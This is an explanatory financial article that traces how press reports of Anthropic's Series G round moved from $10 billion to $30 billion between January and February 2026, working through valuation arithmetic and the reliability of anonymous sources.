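# How Anthropic's Series G Funding Round Grew from $10 Billion to $30 Billion, January–February 2026

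## What does it mean for a company to raise $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Former executives of OpenAI, now its main rival, founded it in 2021. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that write prose and computer code on request. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion by selling new shares to private investors, in a sale called Series G. Five weeks earlier the press had reported a plan to raise $10 billion.

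Anthropic sells access to Claude. Software developers connect their programs to it through an interface (an API) and pay for what they use. Companies and individuals buy subscriptions, and programmers use Claude Code, a tool for writing software that became generally available in May 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of revenue comes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its later stock-market listing, states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

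Anthropic usually publishes its sales as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews obtained the formula from an unnamed source, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced it. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* explains that this calculation assumes a short recent period repeats all year.

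For a company growing this fast, run rate overstates past revenue and understates future revenue. Anthropic's run rate passed $5 billion in August 2025, yet its revenue for the first six months of that year was $1.2 billion. The run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion on 12 February 2026, according to company statements that Willison (2026) collected. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the February run rate implied for a full year.

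Growth of this kind requires spending before it brings in money. Anthropic's operations used $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025, according to Nolan's account of the prospectus. A private company can cover such a gap by selling new shares in funding rounds, which companies letter in order. On 3 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $3.5 billion in its Series E at a $61.5 billion valuation, with the venture firm Lightspeed leading the round. On 2 September, Anthropic (2025) reported raising $13 billion in its Series F at a $183 billion valuation. The investment firm ICONIQ led that round, and other large investors included GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Coatue, an American investment firm. GIC and Coatue later led Series G.

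### The valuation before and after the money

Investors and the company agree on a price for one new share, and the valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares, not an amount anyone pays. A pre-money valuation counts only the shares that exist before the sale, while a post-money valuation also counts the new shares, so it equals the pre-money valuation plus the new investment.

In the plan reported in January, a company worth $350 billion before the round sells $10 billion of new shares. The company is then worth $360 billion because it has $10 billion more in the bank, and the new investors own 10/360 of it, or 2.8%. If $350 billion had been the post-money figure, the company would have been worth only $340 billion before the round, and the same $10 billion would have bought 2.9%. This difference is small, but it grows with the size of the round. With $30 billion of new money,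 the two readings of "$350 billion" would differ by $30 billion in what the company is worth.

The same arithmetic applied to the earlier rounds gives the following figures.

| Round | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | New money as share of post-money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $58 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $170 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
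| Series G as planned in early January 2026 | $10 billion | $350 billion | $360 billion | 2.8% |

Under the January plan, Anthropic's existing owners would have given up a smaller share of the company than in either 2025 round, even though $10 billion is an enormous sum for a private company to raise.

The last column matches actual ownership only if every buyer pays the same price, but buyers in these rounds paid different prices. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a share record kept by a marketplace for private companies, lists $12.58 billion of Series F shares at $140.97 each and another $420 million at $20.93. The cheaper shares probably came from older agreements that had fixed a price in advance, such as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Series G investors bought preferred shares, which, according to Forge, entitle them to get their purchase price back before ordinary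 shareholders are paid if the company is sold or wound up. The valuation applies the price of these protected shares to every share, so it somewhat overstates what the company is worth.

Press reports often don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. A post-money figure usually comes with a phrase like "including the investment", as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), which gave $965 billion for the round after Series G. For the $350 billion figure, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) said on 7 January that it applied "before the new investment", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) called it pre-money four weeks later. But SiliconANGLE (2026), retelling a *Financial Times* story on 18 January, wrote that the valuation would reach $350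 billion once the round was complete, which would make it post-money. Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at $380 billion post-money, so $350 billion was the pre-money valuation.

This confusion also explains why journalists described the same increase in valuation in two ways. On 7 January Reuters' *Anthropic plans new fundraise at $350 billion valuation, sources say* (2026) called it a near doubling in about four months, and so did SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly seeking to raise $10B at $350B valuation* (2026). That matches the $183 billion valuation Anthropic announced with Series F in September, since $350 billion is 1.91 times as much. Later in the month SiliconANGLE wrote "more than double" and mistakenly gave $170 billion as the announced Series F valuation. That figure is the pre-money valuation, and $350 billion is 2.06 times as much.

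"Nearly double" describes the change in the value of owners' shares better than a comparison of the two pre-money valuations, $170 billion and $350 billion, although that comparison looks more consistent. It counts the $13 billion in cash raised in Series F as a gain. After Series F, shareholders owned a company worth $183 billion, including that cash. If the next investors had also valued the company at $183 billion before adding their own money, the pre-money valuation would have risen by $13 billion, but the share price would have stayed the same (assuming no other new shares). The actual price per share rose 84%, slightly less than the 91% rise from $183 billion to $350 billion, because Anthropic had issued some more shares between the rounds.

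### From first talks to announcement

A large private round starts with non-binding talks, in which the company shows investors its accounts and plans and they discuss a price. If the talks go well, the company and one or two investors sign a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price, the intended size of the round and the main rights attached to the shares. Most of the term sheet is not binding either, but it usually includes a binding promise to keep the terms confidential and often one by the company not to seek rival offers for some weeks. By early January, Anthropic had signed a term sheet for $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation, according to Fintech News, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*.

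Lead investors negotiate the term sheet, and the investors who follow accept the price it sets. The leads usually commit some of the larger sums but need not supply most of the money. GIC and Coatue had committed $1.5 billion each, according to the *Financial Times* report that Verdict summarised in January. The remaining $7 billion of the original $10 billion had to come from other investors.

Lawyers then turn the term sheet into contracts, while the investors check the company's books. Morgan Lewis (2026) advised GIC at this stage. The law firm Orrick represented Anthropic, as it had on every earlier round, according to Orrick's *Anthropic Raises $30B Series G at $380B Post-Money Valuation* (2026). The company must also make sure that its charter, the founding document that caps how many shares of each class it may issue, allows for the new shares. The deal becomes binding when the investor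 and the company sign the purchase agreement. The investor must then pay and the company must deliver the shares, subject to any conditions in the contract, such as a regulator's approval.

A round this large rarely closes in one day. At the first close, the investors who are ready sign, pay and receive their shares. The agreement typically lets others join on the same terms at later closes, up to a maximum amount or a final date. Series G seems to have followed this pattern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of 27 January that Anthropic would secure between $10 billion and $15 billion first and complete the raise in the following weeks. On the same day CNBC, in a story that survives in part in Crypto Craft's *Anthropic closes latest funding round above $10 billion and could go higher*, reported that the round had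 closed and that its total might still rise. Both can be true if "closed" referred only to the first close.

The public announcement comes last. It creates no obligations among the parties, and the company can time it to suit itself.

The $10 billion was a target, so the total could change a lot between the term sheet and the final close without anyone breaking a promise. If more investors want shares at the agreed price, the company can sell more of them, which dilutes existing owners by shrinking the percentage they hold. Raising $20 billion instead of $10 billion at the same pre-money valuation would lift the post-money valuation from $360 billion to $370 billion and the new investors' share from 2.8% to 5.4%. The total can also shrink if investors who expressed interest dislike something in the company's books or cannot raise their own money in time. The price is harder to change because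 the lead investors negotiated it and the other investors rely on it, though either side can still try to renegotiate before signing.

### What unnamed sources can establish

Until 12 February, almost everything the public knew about Series G came from "people familiar with the matter". The phrase can refer to anyone with access to the information, such as an employee, a banker, a lawyer, or an investor who joined the round or turned it down. Bloomberg withheld names for the standard reason that the information was private. Readers therefore cannot tell how close a source was to the deal or whether the source gained from publicity. For example, an investor who has already committed may want the round to look popular.

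Such a report can establish that someone the reporter judged well placed gave a certain figure on a certain date. It becomes stronger when other newsrooms confirm it through their own sources. *The Wall Street Journal* published first in January. Reuters had two sources for the $350 billion valuation but credited the $10 billion to the *Journal*. Bloomberg attributed the valuation to several people and the $10 billion to one of them, and added that the total might change. According to *Anthropic to raise $10 billion at $350 billion valuation* (Çelebi, 2026), the technology site TechCrunch confirmed both figures through one person. The valuation therefore had more sources than the amount raised, though two or three newsrooms may have spoken to the same person. Dozens of websites repeated the story without adding any confirmation.

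Early reports of Anthropic's Series F were right about the valuation but not the amount. In mid-August 2025 a person familiar with the round said it would raise between $3 billion and $5 billion at a valuation of $170 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025). Eighteen days later Anthropic announced $13 billion at $183 billion post-money. The reported valuation matched the pre-money figure, but the amount was more than two and a half times the top of the range. The source may have been right in August, since a target can change within two weeks for the same reasons that a term sheet leaves the total open. One earlier round is thin evidence for a rule, but it was the nearest precedent available in January 2026, and it gave readers reason to trust the $350 billion more than the $10 billion.

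Anthropic declined to comment in January. PE Insights' *Sequoia set to join $25bn Anthropic round at $350bn valuation* noted that GIC, Coatue and the venture firm Sequoia also declined. Companies seldom explain such refusals, but the likely reasons are ordinary. Term sheets normally require confidentiality. A company that confirms a figure while still negotiating weakens its bargaining position, and has to correct itself in public if the figure changes. Many private share sales also rely on an exemption in American securities law that lets companies sell shares without registering them but forbids advertising the offer to the general public. If Series G was one of these sales, talking to the press before it closed could have put the exemption at risk. Anthropic was just as guarded in June, under a different rule, when it disclosed its plan for a stock-market listing. Anthropic (2026) gave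 neither a price nor a number of shares, and stated that the notice was "not an offer to sell securities". The refusals to comment are therefore not evidence for or against the reported figures.

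## Had the round already grown when the figure went from $10 billion to $25 billion?

The round had probably not grown much. On 7 January 2026 several newsrooms reported that Anthropic planned to raise $10 billion, and on 18 January the *Financial Times* put the target at $25 billion or more. The later figure included up to $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November, which the earlier figure left out. Without that money, the later figure is $10 billion or more, so the whole difference could come from what was counted, although "or more" means the round may have grown somewhat.

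### Talks before January

The press reported the $350 billion valuation two months before it reported the $10 billion figure. On 5 November 2025, Business Insider reported that Google was in early discussions to put more money into Anthropic, in a round that could value the company at more than $350 billion. Nair (2025), in *Google in early talks to boost investment in Anthropic, Business Insider reports*, relayed the story for Reuters, which could not immediately verify it. Molla reported in Sherwood News that Google already owned 14% of Anthropic and that the deal could take the form of a priced funding round early in 2026, a convertible note, or an arrangement in which Google supplied more cloud computing. The report is therefore weak evidence that anyone was already negotiating Series G, but it does show that people close to the talks had a figure near the eventual price in mind only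 two months after Series F.

The strategic investors came next, on 18 November, when Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, as part of a partnership in which Anthropic also agreed to buy computing capacity from Microsoft. The announcement gave no valuation and no date for the payments. CNBC reported a valuation of $350 billion, according to Semafor's *Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia expand funding wheel* (2025). More important for the later arithmetic, the investment would be part of Anthropic's next funding round, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic* (2025).

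In early December the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for a possible stock-market listing and was also discussing a private round. Other outlets reported the valuation slightly differently. Edwards's *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble* (2025) and Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) put it at $300 billion. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic aiming for valuation of over $300bn* (2025) and a later Reuters report put it at more than $300 billion. TechCentral.ie added that the valuation included the $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia.

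The December valuation of "more than $300 billion" is compatible with January's $350 billion. The apparent dip to $300 billion in December appears only where a retelling dropped the words "more than". If TechCentral.ie's addition is accurate, the *Financial Times* was already treating the strategic investors' money as part of the coming round six weeks before it published the $25 billion figure.

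Nobody seems to have published an amount for the other investors before January.

### The reports of 7 January

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the round first, citing unnamed sources. According to Reuters' summary of that report, GIC and Coatue planned to lead a $10 billion round that could close within weeks, though its size and terms could still change. SiliconANGLE wrote that the $350 billion valuation in the *Journal*'s report was pre-money.

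CNBC reported that Anthropic had signed a term sheet for the same amount at the same valuation. Fintech News appears to follow CNBC's account, although it credits the *Journal* with reporting the term sheet. It attributes the names of the two lead investors to a single source, who requested anonymity because the discussions were confidential. Its sentence about the term sheet does not label the $350 billion as pre-money or post-money.

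Bloomberg, which cited several people for the valuation and one for the amount, described Anthropic as still "in talks" to raise the $10 billion. It named the same leads and also gave the $350 billion as pre-money. *The New York Times* reported the story too, and eWeek's *Anthropic Eyes $10B Funding Round at $350B Valuation* (2026) relayed the *Times*' figure of about $10 billion and its warning that the talks could still change. Outlook Business' *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $10 Bn at About $350 Bn Valuation* cited the same *Times* report for its account that the talks were advanced and that existing shareholders would invest alongside GIC and Coatue.

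Anthropic could have been "in talks" and have "signed a term sheet" at the same time, if it had signed with GIC and Coatue and was still talking to other investors.

### What the $10 billion left out

Two outlets said explicitly that the $10 billion did not include money from the strategic investors, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Decoder's *Claude creator Anthropic reportedly hits $350 billion valuation* said the new capital came on top of the $15 billion the two companies planned to invest. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Double Valuation in New Funding Round* called the round "separate from" Anthropic's partnership with them.

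"Separate" was a little too strong. The payments news site The Paypers, whose wording follows Bloomberg's closely, wrote that Microsoft and Nvidia were also likely to participate in the round, which agrees with what Bloomberg's source had said in November. The statements are consistent if Microsoft and Nvidia would buy shares in the same round as GIC and Coatue, but the $10 billion covered only what the financial investors would pay. A $10 billion total could not have included the full $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia.

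The original $10 billion probably didn't include even a first instalment from Nvidia and Microsoft, although both had promised "up to" their amounts and could in principle have paid a few billion dollars within it. On 27 January the *Financial Times*, as Bloomberg relayed it, described about $20 billion from "venture capitalists and other investors" as double the initial target. Half of that is $10 billion, so the newspaper's sources evidently remembered the original $10 billion as a target for that group. "Other investors" could include Nvidia and Microsoft, but it would be an odd way to refer to them, since the newspaper had listed their commitments separately nine days before.

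On 7 January, SiliconANGLE wrote that the new talks came less than two months after Anthropic's last funding round, which makes sense only if the November deal with Microsoft and Nvidia counts as a completed round of its own. Reuters reported the same day that the last round was Series F, in September. Reuters's date is better because in November the two companies had committed to invest, but Anthropic had not announced a new series of shares.

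Existing shareholders who took the January headlines as a description of the whole round would have expected less than half the dilution implied by the commitments Anthropic already had. If Microsoft and Nvidia also invested their full $15 billion at the same price, the post-money valuation would be $375 billion and the new investors would own 25/375 of the company, or 6.7%, instead of 2.8%.

### The sum behind the $25 billion

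The *Financial Times* report of Sunday 18 January centred on the venture firm Sequoia, which was preparing to invest in Anthropic for the first time, and gave the new total lower down. eWeek's *Sequoia Joins Mega AI Investment in Anthropic* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts. Several people said Anthropic aimed to raise $25 billion or more at a valuation of about $350 billion. GIC and Coatue would put in $1.5 billion each. Microsoft and Nvidia had committed up to $15 billion between them, and venture firms and other investors would contribute "another $10 billion or more".

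The last two items add up to the total:

$15 billion (Microsoft and Nvidia) + $10 billion (everyone else) = $25 billion.

The $10 billion in this sum is the amount the *Journal*, CNBC and Bloomberg had reported eleven days earlier. The other $15 billion had been public since November and is the best documented part, because Anthropic itself had announced it. Anyone who remembered Bloomberg's November story could have worked out the $25 billion on 7 January.

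| Report | Amount | Valuation | What the amount counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Wall Street Journal*, 7 January | $10 billion | $350 billion pre-money | Financial investors only; Microsoft and Nvidia come on top |
| CNBC, 7 January | $10 billion | $350 billion, basis not clear | Probably the same |
| Bloomberg, 7 January | $10 billion | $350 billion pre-money | Probably the same, with Microsoft and Nvidia likely to join the round |
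| *Financial Times*, 18 January | $25 billion or more | About $350 billion, probably pre-money | Up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia, plus $10 billion or more from others |

"Probably pre-money" in the last row is an inference from indirect evidence. Several retellings of the *Financial Times* story compare the $350 billion with a valuation of $170 billion four months earlier, so the comparison most likely came from the newspaper. The $170 billion was the pre-money valuation in Series F, so the $350 billion is probably pre-money too. A post-money reading is also implausible, because with $25 billion of new money it would imply a pre-money valuation of $325 billion, a cut of about 7% in eleven days that no newsroom reported.

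The sum depends on whether the $3 billion from GIC and Coatue is counted within the original $10 billion. If it came on top of the other two items, the total would be $28 billion, which also fits "$25 billion or more", and the financial investors' part would have grown from $10 billion to $13 billion. This is possible but less likely, because GIC and Coatue led the original $10 billion, so their money was part of that figure from the start. The sum also matches the reported $25 billion exactly only if their money is counted there.

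The different totals may reflect the newspapers' different sources and habits. The *Financial Times* had apparently counted the Microsoft and Nvidia money in December, so including it again in January was consistent. Nvidia's commitment was more than three times what GIC and Coatue were putting in together, but Nvidia was not a lead investor because it had made its own agreement with Anthropic weeks before. If the *Journal*'s sources were close to the lead investors, they would naturally have talked about the part of the round that the leads had negotiated and that Anthropic still had to fill. Nobody has said who those sources were, so this explanation is a guess.

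Neither way of counting is wrong, and headline totals for AI rounds often mix the two kinds of money. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for example, had announced a $20 billion round earlier in January, and Tech Monitor listed the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment arm of the network company Cisco as strategic partners in it. But subtracting a figure of one kind from a figure of the other gives a misleading result.

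### How much growth does "or more" allow?

Microsoft and Nvidia had promised "up to" $15 billion, and the financial investors were expected to supply $10 billion "or more". Any amount above $25 billion would therefore have to come from the financial investors, unless Microsoft and Nvidia raised their commitments. So the "or more" attached to the total suggests that somebody thought the financial investors might supply more than the $10 billion expected of them on 7 January.

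Other evidence suggests the same. According to eWeek, Anthropic had not yet decided which investors to let in. A company struggling to fill a round does not usually have that problem, so investors had probably offered more than the original amount. A large increase became public only nine days later, when a report on 27 January put the amount from these investors at $20 billion. A similar round at xAI had also grown, from a target of $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Tech Monitor.

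But "or more" can also be ordinary caution. The *Journal* and Bloomberg had both warned on 7 January that the total might change, and a reporter who hears the same warning from a source on 18 January may well write "$10 billion or more" even if investors have offered no new money. The leads and valuation were also unchanged, and sources still expected the round to close within weeks. This is only weak evidence that the round had not grown, because it later grew with the same leads and valuation.

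The $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia was a maximum, and the sum reaches $25 billion only if they invest all of it in this round. If they had planned to invest only $10 billion by the final close, the financial investors would have needed to supply $15 billion to reach the same total. That would have been 50% more than the original target, but the growth would not have been visible in the $25 billion figure. The completed round did include only "a portion" of the two companies' investments, according to w.media's *Anthropic raises US$ 30 billion in Series G funding*.

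The *Financial Times*'s sources probably didn't have this in mind on 18 January. They gave a separate figure for the financial investors, $10 billion or more, and that minimum brings the total to $25 billion only if Microsoft and Nvidia contribute their full $15 billion. If the sources had already expected less from those two companies, they would have had to give a higher minimum for everyone else. Most likely, the financial investors' target on 18 January was still $10 billion or a little more, and Anthropic was considering offers beyond that.

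The retellings disagree about whether $25 billion was a minimum. eWeek and Tech Monitor gave the total as "$25 billion or more", as did The Next Web's *Sequoia’s big bet on Anthropic* (2026). PYMNTS's *Sequoia Wants In on Anthropic’s $25 Billion Funding Round* wrote "at least $25 billion" but gave the other investors' part as a plain $10 billion. The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise* gave a plain $25 billion in total but "$10 billion or more" from the others. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic’s proposed $25B megaround* (2026) wrote "up to $25 billion", which makes the figure a maximum. Given the agreement among the other outlets, it is fairly safe to conclude that the newspaper's own figures were minimums and that SiliconANGLE got this detail wrong.

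### How the new total came to look like growth

SiliconANGLE's 18 January story didn't mention Microsoft or Nvidia. It compared the $3 billion from GIC and Coatue with the $25 billion target and inferred that "a few other investors" might be involved. Microsoft and Nvidia accounted for up to $15 billion of the remaining $22 billion. The site had reported a $10 billion round on 7 January, so its regular readers would have concluded that the round had grown to two and a half times its original size in eleven days.

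Readers could draw the same inference from other outlets' wording. Neowin's *Anthropic targets massive $350 billion valuation in new funding push* described $25 billion as the amount Anthropic wanted to raise in the round, and The Next Web called it a planned raise. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who had seen $10 billion described the same way a week and a half earlier had no reason to suspect that the two figures covered different investors.

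The Reuters summary of 18 January carried the opposite risk, that readers would count the Microsoft and Nvidia money twice. Palyekar (2026), in *Sequoia to join GIC, Coatue in Anthropic investment, FT reports*, gave the $25 billion target and, a few sentences later, mentioned that Anthropic had secured commitments of up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia "last year", but did not connect the two numbers. Someone reading quickly could add them together and get $40 billion.

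PYMNTS and The Decoder came closest to explaining the change. Both reported in their first stories that the $10 billion excluded Microsoft and Nvidia, and both broke down the $25 billion in their second. PYMNTS had therefore counted the same $15 billion as separate from the round and then, less than two weeks later, as part of it. Neither site pointed out in its second story that the $25 billion included the earlier $10 billion.

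## How did the total reach $30 billion between 27 January and 12 February?

Most of the growth came from investors other than Microsoft and Nvidia. By 27 January, people close to the round expected about $20 billion from the other investors, twice the original target of $10 billion. Those investors probably added several billion dollars more over the next sixteen days. The $30 billion total that Anthropic announced on 12 February also included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November. New demand probably accounted for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the $20 billion increase over the original target, and the rest came from including Microsoft and Nvidia.

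### The two reports of 27 January

The first sign of the increase came on 22 January, when Stock News' *AI Unicorn Anthropic's Latest Funding Frenzy* reported that backers had committed more than Anthropic's previous target. It also said Anthropic was securing at least $1 billion from investors including Coatue, GIC and ICONIQ. Stock News probably left out the word "each". Four days earlier, the *Financial Times* had put GIC and Coatue at $1.5 billion each, and two weeks later Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s more than $20 billion funding to close* repeated Bloomberg's earlier report of more than $1 billion from each of the three.

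On Tuesday 27 January, the *Financial Times* reported, according to Bloomberg's summary, that Anthropic was about to raise roughly $20 billion from venture capitalists and other investors at a valuation of $350 billion, and would secure $10 billion to $15 billion of it as early as that day.

The newspaper's headline figure therefore fell from $25 billion to $20 billion in nine days, even though the money from financial investors doubled. The $25 billion had included up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia, which the $20 billion excluded. eWEEK's *Anthropic Poised for $20B Funding Round* (2026), retelling the story the next day, also kept the two companies' money separate. With the full $15 billion included both times, the figure would have risen from $25 billion on 18 January to $35 billion on 27 January.

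CNBC published its own report that Tuesday, based on three sources. According to the opening paragraph preserved by Crypto Craft, the round had closed above its $10 billion target, with between $10 billion and $15 billion raised at a $350 billion valuation. The sources added that the total could still grow if Microsoft and Nvidia contributed, but CNBC wrote that it was unclear whether they would. In November, Bloomberg Law's source had expected both companies to join this round, so either the plan had become less certain or CNBC's sources didn't know about it.

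The whole round cannot have closed on 27 January, although CNBC's story, read alone, describes a finished round of at most $15 billion, with a possible addition from Microsoft and Nvidia. On 4 February Bloomberg described a fundraising still in progress that could bring in more than $20 billion, and on 6 February it wrote that the deal "has not yet officially closed". CNBC's range is also exactly the amount that the *Financial Times* expected Anthropic to lock in on 27 January, so both were almost certainly describing the first close.

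It is less clear what the investors had done by then. "Closed" could mean that they had signed and paid, or only that Anthropic had settled how much each of them would get. Forge dates all the Series G shares to 12 February, but this doesn't show when the first investors paid, because Forge's dates for Series E and Series F are also the days Anthropic announced those rounds.

CNBC's sources were probably right about the first close, but the part of their account given in the opening paragraph is incomplete, because it names only Microsoft and Nvidia as possible sources of further money. If financial investors had stopped at $15 billion, the total could have reached $30 billion only with the full $15 billion from those two companies, and Anthropic later said the round included only "a portion" of their investments. Financial investors must therefore have supplied more than $15 billion, some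 of it after the first close.

### How a round grows between closes

Investors in a round of this kind usually sign a single purchase agreement, which includes a schedule of buyers. At a later close, a new investor signs the agreement, the company adds the investor's name and amount to the schedule, and the investor pays for its shares.

The earlier investors normally don't have to approve each newcomer, because they accepted the round's maximum size when they signed the agreement. The company needs their consent again only if it wants to exceed that maximum, keep the round open past its deadline or change the terms. Anthropic's agreement may differ in its details, but an arrangement like this would explain how the round kept growing at the price the lead investors had negotiated in early January.

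Enlarging the round has little effect on an early investor, who has little reason to object if they think the price is fair. Forge gives the main Series G price as $259.14 a share, so each additional $1 billion meant about 3.9 million new shares. Suppose an investor put in $1.5 billion at the first close, the amount reported for GIC and for Coatue, and received about 5.8 million shares. If the round had ended at $15 billion, the company would have been worth $365 billion post-money and the investor would have owned 0.41% of it. With the round at $30 billion, the company was worth $380 billion and the investor owned 0.39%. At the round's price, the shares were still worth $1.5 billion because the company had another $15 billion in cash.

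The larger round diluted existing shareholders more. The January plan implied a 2.8% stake for the new investors, and a $15 billion round would have given them 4.1%. The $30 billion round gave them 7.9%.

Anthropic had made room in its charter for about $31 billion of Series G shares by 26 January, the day before the *Financial Times* and CNBC stories. The rise in the reported figures, from about $20 billion to "more than $20 billion" to $30 billion, therefore shows when reporters learned of the money but is little evidence of when Anthropic decided it might accept it. The company could still have stopped well below that ceiling, because authorising extra shares is less trouble than running out of them halfway through a round.

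The ceiling was also too low for Microsoft and Nvidia to invest their full $15 billion alongside about $20 billion from financial investors, which would have made $35 billion in total. Unless Anthropic planned to amend the charter again, it must already have expected either less than $20 billion from financial investors or no more than about $11 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia in this round. The second is more likely, because the *Financial Times* reported the $20 billion figure only a day later.

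### "More than $20 billion"

For the next two weeks Bloomberg's figure barely changed. Its 4 February story, which was mainly about a plan to let employees sell some of their shares, mentioned that the round could raise more than $20 billion, still at a $350 billion valuation.

The next report, from Bloomberg, appeared on Friday 6 February, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Days Away From Concluding $20 Billion Funding Round*. It said Anthropic was working out the final details and could close the round the following week. The expected amount was still more than $20 billion at a $350 billion valuation. Bloomberg's sources said this was more than double what Anthropic had first sought, and attributed the increase partly to excess investor interest.

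On 10 February, two days before the announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. The story still described the overall round as more than $20 billion.

It is unclear whether "more than $20 billion" included the money from Microsoft and Nvidia. The 6 February story mentioned the large commitments from Coatue, GIC and ICONIQ "in addition to as much as $15 billion" from the two companies, which fits either reading. The word "overall" four days later suggests that the figure included them, but the comparison with the original $10 billion target suggests otherwise, since that target had covered only financial investors.

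TechCrunch took the first view, reporting on 9 February in *Anthropic closes in on $20B round* that Nvidia and Microsoft were said to be supplying the bulk of the funding. If that were right, the two companies would have provided more than half of a round slightly above $20 billion, and financial investors around $10 billion or less. The apparent doubling of the round would then have come entirely from a wider count.

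TechCrunch was probably wrong. Both reports of 27 January said financial investors would put in $10 billion to $15 billion at the first close alone, and the *Financial Times* said more would follow. The final figures don't fit TechCrunch's account either, because more than half of the $30 billion came from financial investors.

The site also seems to have had no separate information about the split. The seven firms it names as expected to take part (Altimeter, Sequoia, Lightspeed, Menlo, Coatue, ICONIQ and GIC) are the same seven financial investors that Bloomberg had named three days earlier. The writer most likely read Bloomberg's ambiguous sentence to mean that $15 billion was part of a $20 billion round, which would make Microsoft and Nvidia the main investors.

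### The announcement of 12 February

Anthropic announced on Thursday 12 February that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) described the deal as completed.

GIC and Coatue led the round, as planned. The announcement also named five co-leads: D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX, but gave no amount for any investor. Forge's share record supports the total. It lists four classes of Series G shares, for $15.16 billion, $14.06 billion, $0.50 billion and $0.28 billion, which add up to $30.0 billion.

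The announced total was up to $10 billion higher than the figure Bloomberg had given two days before. Part of that gap is probably the Microsoft and Nvidia money, if Bloomberg's sources had left it out. Caution may explain another part, because "more than $20 billion" is also true of $30 billion, and a reporter who cannot confirm the final total has good reason to use a figure that is certain.

Some of the money probably arrived late. Of the five co-leads, only ICONIQ appears among the investors that Bloomberg's summary listed on 27 January, and MGX was still negotiating on 10 February. This is weak evidence, since reporters seldom learn the full list of investors in a round before it closes. Co-leads also do not necessarily invest very large amounts. If MGX invested the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bloomberg reported, it supplied less than 4% of the round.

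### How much of the tripling was new demand?

The four totals count different things, and the table separates them. The estimates for 12 February are worked out below it.

| Date | Headline total | From financial investors | From Microsoft and Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 January | $10 billion | $10 billion | Not counted (up to $15 billion promised) |
| 18 January | $25 billion or more | $10 billion or more | Up to $15 billion |
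| 27 January | About $20 billion | About $20 billion | Not counted (up to $15 billion promised) |
| 12 February | $30 billion | More than $15 billion, probably $23.6–27.5 billion | Less than $15 billion, probably $2.5–6.4 billion |

Here "new demand" means money from financial investors beyond the $10 billion they were originally meant to supply. The announcement alone shows only that Microsoft and Nvidia invested some, but not all, of their $15 billion. New demand was therefore more than $5 billion and less than $20 billion, which is between a quarter and nearly all of the increase from $10 billion to $30 billion. If the *Financial Times* was right that financial investors were prepared to invest about $20 billion, and none of them dropped out, new demand made up at least half of the increase.

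Accounts that Microsoft and Nvidia published later in 2026 narrow this further. A company that owns shares in a private business often records them at the price it paid until similar shares sell at a new price. Nvidia (2026) describes this method in its report for the quarter ending 26 July, and Microsoft probably used a similar one. Anthropic's next round, Series H, set a new price on 28 May. Forge lists that price as $589.01 a share, 2.27 times the Series G price, so each dollar invested in Series G would have produced a gain of about $1.27.

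Microsoft's results for April to June included a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Dividing by 1.27 gives the amount invested:

$3.2 billion ÷ 1.27 ≈ $2.5 billion.

That is half of the $5 billion Microsoft had promised, which fits well with "a portion". The calculation requires the $3.2 billion to be a pre-tax figure, and it appears to be. Axios also reported that the gain added 33 cents to earnings per share. Multiplied by Microsoft's share count, that is roughly a quarter less than $3.2 billion, about what one would expect after tax.

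The result still assumes that Microsoft bought its shares at the main Series G price, recorded no gain on them before April, and then raised their value to the full Series H price. If it raised their value by less, it must have invested more than $2.5 billion to show the same gain.

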